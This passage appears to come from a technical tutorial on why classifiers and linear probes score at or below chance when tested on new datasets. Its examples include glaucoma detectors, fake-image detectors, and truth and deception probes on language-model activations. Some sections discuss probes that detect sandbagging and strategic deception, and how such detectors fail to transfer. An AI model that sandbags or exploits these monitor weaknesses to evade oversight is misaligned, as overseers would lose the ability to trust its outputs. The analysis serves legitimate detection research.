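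Thirteen of the fifteen networks trained on ACRIMA ranked their validation images perfectly, so many thresholds worked equally well on those images and the choice among them was arbitrary. On RIM-ONE DL, the fifteen networks correctly identified 91.7% of glaucoma cases but only 18.7% of healthy eyes. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of those two shares, was 0.55, where chance is 0.50. After Rahman and colleagues reset the thresholds using a tenth of the target images, both shares were about 60%. Balanced accuracy rose only to 0.60, because the AUROC for this pair was 0.66 and changing the threshold can't improve the ranking. Averaged over all dataset pairs, resetting the thresholds raised balanced accuracy from 0.616 to 0.639.

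### A target with no signal to learn

Rahman and colleagues also tested the 45 networks on a fourth dataset, G1020, from an eye clinic in Kaiserslautern, Germany. The AUROCs ranged from 0.458 to 0.529 and averaged 0.493. Even the networks trained on ORIGA, which had averaged 0.750 on the other two targets, scored at chance level on G1020.

The change of dataset can't fully explain the networks' chance-level scores on this clinic's photographs. Rahman and colleagues also computed the target-trained score for the same five kinds of network, training and testing them on G1020, and the average AUROC was still only 0.523.

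*G1020* (Bajwa, Singh and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, also reports a result at chance level. The network was trained in cross-validation that kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. It flagged 19% of the glaucoma images and 18% of the healthy ones, as random flagging would. The same kind of network did much better on ORIGA, where it flagged 56% of the glaucoma images and 8% of the healthy ones.

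Bajwa and colleagues blame the photographs, which the clinic took in routine practice, often with the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) far from the centre. But a simple measurement suggests that the problem goes beyond the framing. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a hollow in the disc, so the ratio of cup height to disc height should be larger in affected eyes. Off-centre photographs would hardly affect this ratio, because an expert had outlined both structures by hand. Rahman and colleagues found that the ratio averaged 0.469 in glaucoma images and 0.461 in healthy ones, and had an AUROC of only 0.526.

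The labels might partly explain the low scores on G1020. The dataset gives one diagnosis per patient, so a photograph of a patient's healthy eye could carry the glaucoma label. Rahman and colleagues don't claim that the labels are wrong, and they point out that their cropping left the disc small in the G1020 images. Sourav and colleagues prepared the images differently and trained on other data, but their two main models still scored 0.520 and 0.514, so the cropping probably isn't the only cause.

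Whatever the cause, G1020 is useless for comparing these detectors, because a model that recognises glaucoma in general and one that has learned the colours of a particular camera would both score about 0.5 on it.

However, a target-trained score near chance shows only that this kind of model didn't find the signal in this amount of data, not that the signal is absent. Small networks trained on a dataset can score lower than a model that never trained on it, as happened on ORIGA. Rahman and colleagues' networks, trained on ORIGA, averaged 0.808 on held-out ORIGA images. Hemelings and colleagues (2023), in *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, tested a model on thirteen outside datasets. According to Sourav and colleagues, that model was trained on 23,930 images from a single glaucoma clinic and scored 0.854 on ORIGA, although the two groups tested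 on different numbers of images.

A target-trained score can also be too high, either because the target has a shortcut of its own, as in the cow example with the fully reversed grass, or because it contains duplicate images. Sourav and colleagues found that the public copies of G1020 and ORIGA they downloaded contain every image twice under different names. A random split of such a dataset puts many images in both the training set and the test set, so a model may score above chance only because it has memorised them.

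### A signal that the model misses

If the target-trained score is high and the transferred score is low, the target contains useful information that the transferred model isn't using properly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found this with linear probes for deception in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on replies from role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other collections. Two came from a scenario about insider trading, and the third was about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can on a task.

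The role-play probe scored 0.874 on one of the insider-trading collections but only 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on the sandbagging replies scored 0.869 in cross-validation. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that captured little of it.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, and stopped when the gain was negligible. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data and used the target labels only to choose the components.

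| Target | Role-play probe | Trained on the target | Role-play probe, components chosen with target labels | Role-play probe, components chosen without target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

With about 14 well-chosen components, the sandbagging score rose to 0.832, but the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full set of activations. This is consistent with the probe relying mostly on features specific to role-play.

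The 0.832 isn't a fair cross-dataset score, because the search used target labels. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on replies the search hadn't used, but that doesn't fix the problem. If several components separate the sandbagging replies for reasons unrelated to deception, some of their role-play weights will have the right sign by luck, and the search will pick those. The last column is the fairer test. A language model read the role-play replies at the two extremes of each component, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. Using only the 19 top-rated components raised the insider-trading score a lot but raised the sandbagging score only to 0.662. So the experiment shows that the information is there, but it is less clear that a probe trained on role-play alone could find it.

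### A real cue and a reversed shortcut that cancel

A model that uses a real cue can also score 0.5 if a shortcut pulls its predictions the other way by the same amount, as the grass did for the cow model. The average score doesn't show this, but comparing scores between groups of examples with different values of the shortcut can.

Duan's experiments with JPEG compression give an example of what such a check can find. Compression discards fine detail, and many image generators leave traces in that detail. Duan trained one detector on ordinary photos and on versions of them rebuilt by part of an image generator. For a second detector, Duan compressed the real photos but not the rebuilt ones, so that compression became a sign of a real image. The table gives the percentage of images in each group that each detector classified correctly.

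| Detector | Real | Real, compressed | AI-generated | AI-generated, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 3.2 |
| Only real photos compressed in training | 26.6 | 83.1 | 100 | 21 |

The second detector scores 92% on images whose compression follows the training pattern (real photos compressed, generated images not) and 24% on images where the pattern is reversed. Its average over the four groups is 58%, which could be mistaken for the score of a model that has learned little. If 39% of a collection's images were of the first kind and 61% of the second, the detector would score about 50%.

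Comparing only examples that have the same shortcut feature shows whether the model also learned a real cue. Among uncompressed images, the second detector flagged all the generated ones and 73% of the real ones, so it had learned some genuine difference. Among compressed images, it hardly distinguished the two, flagging 21% of the generated ones and 17% of the real ones. For the cow model, comparing only animals with equally green backgrounds would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.76.

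On compressed images, the first detector is right 50% of the time because it labels nearly everything real. Duan's frequency analysis shows that compression hides the generator's traces, so a new threshold might not help this detector much. Measuring its AUROC would show whether it could.

### Too few examples

Rahman and colleagues used 153 images, 44 of them with glaucoma, to test networks trained on G1020. The 15 runs gave AUROCs from 0.433 to 0.617. With so few images, guessing gives an AUROC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of tests, so a network with a true AUROC of 0.58 could easily score 0.50 in a single test.

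The evidence for the networks trained elsewhere is stronger because they were tested on all 1,020 images. With that many images, guessing gives scores of roughly 0.46 to 0.54, or a slightly wider range because the images come from only 432 patients. The 45 results fit this range well. Bajwa and colleagues' cross-validation also used every image for testing, so it is better evidence about training on G1020 than the 15 runs, which reused three small test sets.

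Before interpreting a score at chance, it is worth working out the range of scores that random guessing would produce with the same numbers of positives and negatives. If a model with a true score in that range would still be useful, the test is too small to rule out a useful model.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Scores can also fall towards chance because the new data contain less information, even if the model uses what is there just as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to separate the two for probes. The floor is the score reachable from simple inputs alone, and the ceiling is the best score reachable from everything the model received. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe captures is

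$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. For each study, the model received an estimate of the effect and its sampling variance, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance. To weight the studies properly, the model had to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. Garg's probe tried to predict the total weight of the studies from the model's activations. The floor was the best prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling was the best prediction from the variances and the estimates together. Garg could compute both exactly, having generated the data.

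Garg then shifted the data so that most of the spread in the estimates came from chance rather than from real differences between studies. The scores below are R² values for predicting the total weight.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom captured | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom didn't fall. The ceiling dropped because the estimates had become too noisy to reveal much about the differences between studies. Garg proves that headroom can also vanish because the floor rises. If the quantity being predicted stops depending on anything hidden, simple inputs are enough to predict it, and the floor reaches the ceiling. In both cases, a probe has little room to show that the model has worked anything out.

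The transformer itself still predicted much worse on the shifted data, where its error rose 12- to 15-fold. On the original data, its error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows the true differences between studies, but on the shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's error. Users care about the error, and the share of headroom helps to explain it.

The floor matters just as much for high scores. Garg computed floors for published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy, and the probes reached 0.94 to 0.98. A high score is more impressive when the floor is low. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements comparing numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. A word-count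 classifier trained on the number statements got 0.49 on the translations, and the probes got 0.97.

Nobody can compute the ceiling exactly for most real datasets, so the target-trained score has to serve as an estimate. On sandbagging, with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.869, Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe scored 29% of the way from floor to ceiling. On the insider-trading collection where it did best, the target-trained score was 0.950 and the probe scored 83% of the way. These percentages are probably too high if a better classifier could beat the target-trained probe, and a classifier that read only the words of the replies might raise the floor above 0.5. The calculation is unreliable on G1020, because the estimated gap of 0.023 between floor and ceiling is smaller than the noise in the scores.

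### Which check to run

The cheapest checks come first in the table.

| Check | Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the scores that guessing would give with this many positives and negatives | The range includes scores that would be useful | Too few examples | Collect more target examples |
| Compute AUROC next to accuracy | AUROC is well above 0.5 | The threshold no longer fits | Reset it on a small labelled sample of the target |
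| Rescore with a suspected shortcut held fixed | The score rises above chance | A real cue and a reversed shortcut cancel | Balance the shortcut in the source data and retrain |
| Train the same kind of model on the target | It is also near chance | No signal that this kind of model can learn | Check the labels and image preparation, and try a stronger model |
| Train the same kind of model on the target | It scores well | The transferred model relies on the wrong feature | Train on more varied sources, then test on a target not used for any of these checks |

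## What does a score below chance show?

A model that ignores its input has an AUROC of about 0.5, so a model that scores 0.28 on a large test must be responding to something in the data. Multiplying all its outputs by −1 reverses the order of every pair, so an AUROC of $a$ becomes $1-a$, in this case 0.72. The spam filter ranked 18 of its 24 pairs of emails correctly, so the reversed filter would rank only the other 6 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.25. Similarly, if a classifier with two possible answers is right 7% of the time, swapping its answers makes it right 93% of the time.

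One low score can be bad luck. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, guessing gives an AUROC outside the range from 0.39 to 0.61 in about one test in twenty. Half of those scores are on the low side, so a test for luck must be two-sided. If the score stays well below 0.5 on a large target dataset, either the model has learned something that predicts the opposite label there, or the test procedure has lowered the score. The first explanation includes the case where the two datasets code their labels oppositely, which is worth ruling out early.

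### Which way the learned direction points

For a linear model, the AUROC formula from the cow example shows when the ranking reverses. The weights $w$ now come from the source, while the difference between the class means, $d$, and the covariance matrix, $S$ (averaged over the two classes), come from the target:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top S w}}\right)$$

The denominator is always positive, so the score falls below 0.5 exactly when $w \cdot d$ is negative, which means the source direction points against the target's class difference.

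To see how far below, compare $w$ with the best linear direction for the target, which is $v = S^{-1}d$. The comparison uses a cosine weighted by the covariance:

$$c = \frac{w^\top S v}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}\,\sqrt{v^\top S v}}$$

This is an ordinary cosine, except that directions in which the target's examples vary a lot count for more. The weighting makes sense because a direction in which the examples barely vary can hardly change any example's score, even if the model gives it a large weight.

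Since $Sv = d$, the numerator is just $w \cdot d$. The second square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{d^\top S^{-1} d}$, which is the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations along the best direction. Call it $D$. Then $w \cdot d / \sqrt{w^\top S w}$ equals $cD$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{cD}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A model with the best direction has $c = 1$ and scores $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$. Because $c$ lies between −1 and 1, a transferred linear model can't score higher than $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$ or lower than $1 - \Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$.

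| $c$ | Best possible score 0.75 | Best possible score 0.95 | Best possible score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| −0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Suppose a target-trained probe scores 0.95 and a probe from another dataset scores 0.28. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, so $D = 1.645 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.33$, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.28) = -0.583$, so $c = -0.583/1.645 = -0.35$. The source direction points partly against the target's best direction, at an angle of about 111°, which is closer to a right angle than to a full reversal. By comparison, the cow model with fully reversed grass has $c = -0.6$.

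The size of $c$ depends on the target-trained score, but its sign doesn't. If the target-trained probe had too little data and the best possible score is really 0.99, the same 0.28 gives $c = -0.25$.

### Truth probes and inverted expectations

The figures in that calculation are close to those in a real case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones, using five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and mostly did well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones.

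They also built a dataset in which true statements count as lies. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the other truth types.

The labels may explain this score. If the probe had learned only whether a statement is literally true, it would have learned this with the sign reversed and would score close to 0 on other datasets. If it had learned only something peculiar to the role-play, it would score about 0.5. A score of 0.28 fits a mixture of the two, although other mixtures of features could produce the same score.

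In the opposite direction, probes trained on the ordinary truth types scored about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying and on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The two directions can give different scores because $c$ uses the target's covariance and class difference, and both change when the two datasets swap roles.

Ying and colleagues then plotted each pair's AUROC against a weighted cosine between the source probe and a probe trained on the target. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probes transferred, because most of the 8,192 activation dimensions hardly vary but together outweigh the few that matter.

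Their cosine differs slightly from $c$, because it uses the covariance of all the target's examples together. That covariance includes the gap between the class means, and for balanced classes it equals $S + \frac{1}{4}dd^\top$. The two cosines always have the same sign, and one converts into the other:

$$c_{\text{total}} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + D^2/4}{1 + c^2D^2/4}}$$

In the worked case, $c = -0.35$ becomes $c_{\text{total}} = -0.50$.

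*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a follow-up, explains the straight line. As a probe separates the target's classes better, its AUROC and $c_{\text{total}}$ both level off towards 1. They do so at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. With the within-class version, the two curves no longer match in this way, and the fit drops from 0.98 to 0.83. Across 24 datasets and three language models, R² stayed above 0.93 in every condition for the total version but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine.

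Much of an R² of 0.98 between the cosine and the AUROC comes from arithmetic. For balanced classes with Gaussian scores, both are functions of the same ratio, so a tight fit mainly confirms that the scores are close to Gaussian. It doesn't explain why one kind of lying shares a direction with ordinary falsehood and another doesn't. Calculating the cosine also takes labelled target examples, so it can't be used to predict the AUROC before those are available.

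The value of $c$ inferred from a score also depends on $D$. In the follow-up, the estimated $D$ was above 20 for every truth dataset. At that distance, a score of 0.28 corresponds to $c = -0.04$ rather than −0.35. But $D$ was estimated from the same examples that trained the target probe, in a space with thousands of dimensions, which probably makes the classes look further apart than they would on new examples. Estimating $D$ from a target-trained probe's scores on held-out examples is safer.

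### Unrelated or reversed?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an even larger reversal. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to tell whether an answer is correct. They then tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. The last column below is $c$, calculated from the two scores with the formula.

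| Language model | Trained on HaluEval | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on HaluEval | Implied $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.992 | 0.181 | −0.38 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.985 | 0.215 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.984 | 0.237 | −0.33 |
| GPT-2 | 0.977 | 0.266 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.986 | 0.325 | −0.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.982 | 0.472 | −0.03 |

Cho and colleagues found that the cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute value of 0.08, and they call the two essentially orthogonal. They interpret the low scores as a sign of "a direction that is present but pointed elsewhere".

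The second half of this reading is right, but orthogonality can't be the explanation. A direction orthogonal to the best one, in the weighted sense that determines scores, has $c = 0$ and scores 0.5. Even a weighted cosine of −0.08 would give Qwen2-7B a score of 0.43, far above its 0.24. The reported 0.08 appears to be an ordinary cosine, which is a poor guide to transfer, and taking the absolute value removes the sign, which matters most here.

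Luck is a better alternative explanation. Two random directions in a space of $k$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. Cho and colleagues estimate that the activations at the best layer effectively have only 8 to 12 dimensions, so an unrelated direction might reach ±0.3 by chance. But if luck were the explanation, about half of the models should score above 0.5, and all six score below it. If the six were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The evidence is weaker than that because they share both datasets and three of them belong to one family. Still, it would be odd for the sign to be the same across three families of models if nothing in the datasets were causing it.

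The probe for GPT-2, the smallest model, scores 0.977 when trained and tested on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. Given those two low scores, knowledge of the answers is unlikely to explain the high one. HaluEval's hallucinated answers probably differ from its correct ones in something easy to detect, such as length or style. If that feature goes with correct answers in the training dataset and wrong answers in the test dataset, the probe scores below chance. Cho and colleagues found that answer length hardly predicts correctness on TruthfulQA (0.54), but a check on one dataset can't rule out a cue that reverses on another. Training a classifier on the words of TruthfulQA answers and scoring it on HaluEval would test this explanation.

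### Larger than, smaller than

Garg ran this kind of test on simpler statements from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). One of their datasets contains sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and another makes the same comparisons with "smaller". Replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes a true sentence false without changing the numbers.

A classifier whose only input is which words and letter sequences occur can learn from the "larger" sentences that a sentence opening with "ninety" is usually true and one ending in "ninety" is usually false. This rule is 99% accurate on new "larger" sentences but wrong every time on the "smaller" sentences.

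| Trained on, tested on | Wording only | Probe on Llama-2-13B | Probe on Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than", "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| City statements, the same with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

These are accuracies, with chance at 0.50. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scores almost as low as the wording classifier, so it probably detects something like "the first number is big" rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations and found that the true and false sentences of the two datasets separate in opposite directions in this model. In the 70-billion-parameter model they separate along a common direction, but the probe still gets only 0.55, perhaps because it combines a real truth signal with a reversed cue that nearly cancels it.

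In the second row, the cause is memorisation instead. The negated dataset repeats each city statement with "not" inserted and the label flipped. A decision-tree classifier that has memorised that "Paris" and "France" appear together in a true sentence is therefore wrong about "The city of Paris is not in France". The larger language model does worse than the smaller one here, so using a larger model doesn't reliably remove the problem.

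Marks and Tegmark explain such cases with two features: truth itself, which goes with the label "true" in both datasets, and another feature that goes with "true" in one dataset and "false" in the other. For the city statements, they suggest that the second feature is close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so the plain sentence linking them is true and the negated one is false. The probability of the text follows the same pattern. The correlation between truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85 among the plain city statements and −0.63 among the negated ones. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelier text is not reliably true.

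### Flipping the sign, or training on both

Flipping the sign of a probe that scores 0.28 gives a probe that scores 0.72. But it takes labelled examples from the target dataset to know that the sign needs flipping, and the right sign can differ between targets. The TruthfulQA probe on Qwen2-7B scored 0.68 on SciQ, 0.68 on CommonsenseQA, 0.72 on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and 0.24 on HaluEval. Flipping it would raise the HaluEval score to 0.76 and lower the other three to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.28.

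Reporting the higher of $a$ and $1-a$ is also a way of tuning on the target. The result can never be below 0.5, so random rankings score above 0.5 on average. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, they would average about 0.55.

Researchers can choose the probe's sign fairly by using a few labelled target examples and scoring on the rest. If the true AUROC is 0.28, the probe ranks a random negative above a random positive 72% of the time, so a majority vote over eleven such pairs picks the correct sign about 94% of the time. Researchers should describe the flipped probe as adapted to the target. Flipping recovers only part of the available signal. In the worked case it gives an AUROC of 0.72, while a probe trained on the target reaches 0.95.

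Training on both datasets of a reversed pair can stop a probe from relying on the feature that reverses. Suppose a probe's weights are the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. In the "larger than" data, the feature for the size of the first number is, say, 1 unit higher on average for true statements, and in the "smaller than" data it is 1 unit lower. If the two datasets are pooled in equal numbers, the difference is 0, so the probe gives that feature no weight. A truth feature that is 1 unit higher for true statements in both datasets keeps its full weight. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved transfer on average, including to datasets very unlike number comparisons.

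Cho and colleagues trained probes on several question sets together and tested them on the one left out. For the five instruction-tuned models, AUROC averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER was 0.39 to 0.66 with single-dataset probes and 0.73 to 0.91 with joint training. Mistral-7B's average rose from 0.394, which is below chance, to 0.806. The GPT-2 models, which are older, smaller and not instruction-tuned, gained at most 5 points. The averages exclude HaluEval, so they don't show whether joint training would have corrected the largest reversals.

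Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains at once, and it did about as well on each as the best single probe. They tested it on new examples from the same domains, so the result shows that one direction can work on all of them, including the inverted one, but not that a probe would find that direction without training on examples of every kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still get past a broadly trained detector.

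### Four runs with no correct answers

In the cases so far, a fault in the model caused the below-chance score. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a carefully designed and analysed experiment in which the accuracy is 0%.

A researcher wants to know whether brain activity differs between two conditions, A and B. Each of four scanning runs contains one trial of each. Since the order of trials might matter, the researcher counterbalances it, putting A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the conditions make no difference and only order does, so activity measures 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second.

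| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A |
| Measurement in A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Measurement in B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, and a t-test, the standard comparison of two means, correctly finds no difference.

Next the researcher trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. When run 1 is left out, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A (mean 16.7) and 20, 10 and 10 for B (mean 13.3), so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A measures 10 and B measures 20, so it gets both wrong. When run 3 is left out, the classifier learns that high values mean B, and again gets both wrong. It gets both wrong whichever run is left out, so its accuracy is 0%.

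The counterbalancing causes this. Order cancels out over all four runs, so when one run is left out of the training set, most of the remaining three have the opposite order. Leaving out two runs at a time, one of each order, fixes the problem. In the test set, the values 10 and 20 then each belong once to A and once to B, so any rule based on the value gets exactly half right.

Choosing the order of each run by coin toss also gives 50%, but only on average. In three experiments out of eight, two runs have each order and the accuracy is 0%. In half of them, the split is three to one and the accuracy is 75%. In one out of eight, all runs have the same order and the accuracy is 100%. No single experiment gives the correct 50%, so it makes sense that Görgen and colleagues consider this a poor solution.

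If reaction times also depend only on trial order, the usual control analysis, a t-test, finds no difference between conditions and misses the fault. Görgen and colleagues recommend putting the control data through the same analysis as the main data. Feeding the trial number (1 or 2) to the cross-validated classifier gives 0% accuracy, so the fault can be traced to trial order before any brain data are collected.

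### Leaving out one example at a time

An even simpler classifier, which ignores the features and predicts the more common label in its training data, can get every test example wrong. This happens with five positive and five negative examples when each is left out of training in turn and used as the test. Leaving out a positive gives a training set of four positives and five negatives, so the classifier predicts negative, and leaving out a negative makes it predict positive. Görgen and colleagues credit Ron Kohavi with making this observation in 1995.

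Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the same leak affects real models. With $N$ examples whose labels average $\mu$, leaving out an example with label $y$ changes the average label of the training set to

$$\frac{\mu N - y}{N-1}$$

For the ten examples, the average training label is 4/9 when the left-out example is positive and 5/9 when it is negative. A model that outputs this average scores every positive below every negative, so its AUROC is 0. Heavily regularised models behave a little like this, because their predictions stay close to the training average when the features don't help.

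Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, on which a fair test should give an average score of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out testing, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method were much less biased, averaging 0.48. The bias shrinks as more samples are left out at a time, but doesn't quite disappear. On 49 public datasets, correcting for the leak raised logistic regression's median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets scored exactly 0 before the correction, but none scored below 0.4 afterwards.

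Their correction removes one random training example of the opposite class each time, so that every training set has the same balance. Giving every test group exactly the same class balance also works. The leak biases the score when researchers pool the outputs of different models into one ranking. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that calculating the AUROC within each test group and averaging the results removes the negative bias, though the average is noisy for small datasets.

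### Anti-learning

Classifiers score below chance on some datasets even when every split is balanced. Görgen and colleagues cite Kowalczyk (2007), who calls this effect anti-learning and shows that it can affect many kinds of classifier at once.

Four points at the corners of a square are enough to produce a score below chance. The corners (0,0) and (1,1) are positive, and (0,1) and (1,0) are negative. Hold out (0,0) and (0,1), one of each class, and train on (1,1) and (1,0). In the training pair the positive has the higher second coordinate, so the classifier learns that a high second coordinate means positive. It then calls (0,0) negative and (0,1) positive. Both answers are wrong because each held-out point is closer to the training point of the opposite class than to the one of its own class. Holding out any other side of the square gives the same result.

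The below-chance score depends on the held-out points being corners that the classifier has never seen. With a hundred examples at each corner, a random split would put some examples from every corner into training, and a flexible classifier would do well. Fresh samples from one large population can't produce a below-chance score on average, at least for a classifier whose weights are the difference between the class means in its training sample. Over many training samples, those weights average $d$, the difference between the class means in the population, so the average gap between the scores of positives and negatives is $d \cdot d$, which is never negative.

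### Low accuracy on a single class

Accuracy below 50% on a collection with only one class doesn't show that a detector ranks harmless prompts above malicious ones. The detector on the smaller Qwen model caught none of the prompts in one of Fomin's purely malicious collections, so its accuracy there was 0%. If every prompt in that collection scored 0.3 and harmless prompts scored 0.1, the ranking would be perfect, but the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 would still be 0%.

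On a dataset that contains only malicious samples, a guesser that answers "malicious" a tenth of the time gets 10%, so 50% is not the chance level. Low accuracy on such a dataset shows only that most of the model's scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

### What can go wrong in leave-one-dataset-out

Testing a fixed model on an independently collected dataset avoids label leaks, because the model's training doesn't change with the choice of test examples. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the training data do change with the test dataset, and the problems of leaving out runs and single examples return on a larger scale.

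With six datasets of 1,000 examples each, three entirely positive and three entirely negative, leaving out a positive dataset makes 40% of the training examples positive, and leaving out a negative one makes 60% positive. A model that has learned only this average gives 0.4 to all positives and 0.6 to all negatives, so its pooled AUROC is 0, and so is its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. The training class balance has leaked the label of the held-out dataset. Fomin's benchmark, which has eleven single-class collections, is open to the same leak, though the score of a detector with a strong signal would fall much less. Giving every training set the same class balance removes the leak. When the test datasets contain both classes, computing a separate AUROC for each dataset also removes it, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change their order.

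Counterbalancing is harder to spot, and computing separate AUROCs doesn't prevent it. Suppose a developer worries that prompt length gives away the label, and assembles four datasets in which malicious prompts are longer in two and shorter in the other two. Over the whole pool, length doesn't predict the label. But if a dataset with long malicious prompts is left out, the model learns from the remaining three that malicious prompts are short. Balancing length within each dataset avoids this, as does leaving out one dataset of each kind together. Natural opposites, such as the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, also need to be left out together, since leaving out only one keeps its opposite in training.

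| Cause of a low score | Fixed model, independent target | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction opposes the target's class difference | Yes | Yes |
| Labels coded the other way round | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold in the wrong place | Yes, in accuracy | Yes, in accuracy |
| Left-out labels shift the training balance | No | Yes, in accuracy and pooled AUROC |
| A cue balanced only across the whole pool | No | Yes, in every metric |
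| Anti-learning | Not on average, if the target is a fresh sample from the source's population | Yes, when a cue's sign differs between datasets |

The advice of Görgen and colleagues applies directly to leave-one-dataset-out testing, where it means rerunning the whole loop with only the suspected cue as input, or with random numbers in place of the features. With random numbers, a fair procedure should average about 0.5 over many repetitions. If the average is much lower, the low score on the real data may also come from the procedure.

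## How does a permutation test tell a real score from luck?

An analysis run on random numbers should score about 0.5 on average, but single runs vary, sometimes landing well above or below that. Judging whether a score of 0.65 is real requires knowing how often luck alone produces a score that high. A permutation test estimates this from the data by shuffling the labels many times and rescoring after each shuffle.

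### How far guessers stray from chance

Suppose a test set has 20 positive and 20 negative cases, and a guesser flips a fair coin for each. About 96% of guessers get between 14 and 26 answers right, an accuracy between 35% and 65%. One in 25 scores 65% or more. If twenty teams each test a model that does no better than guessing on 40 cases, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them gets 65% or better.

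The range narrows slowly, because it takes four times as many cases to halve it.

| Cases, half of them positive | Accuracy of about 95% of coin-flippers | AUROC of about 95% of random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20–80% | 0.12–0.88 |
| 40 | 35–65% | 0.32–0.68 |
| 200 | 43–57% | 0.42–0.58 |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0.46–0.54 |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 0.49–0.51 |

The AUROC column comes from the standard deviation of a random ranking of $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, which is $\sqrt{(P+N+1)/(12PN)}$.

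Trained models can also score above chance by luck. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a study by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets whose labels carried no information. When researchers train, tune and test on the same small collection, the spread of chance scores depends on every step they took, and no simple formula gives it.

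### The test, step by step

1. Compute the score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples. This keeps the numbers of positives and negatives but destroys any link between inputs and labels.
3. Repeat the analysis with the shuffled labels and record the score.
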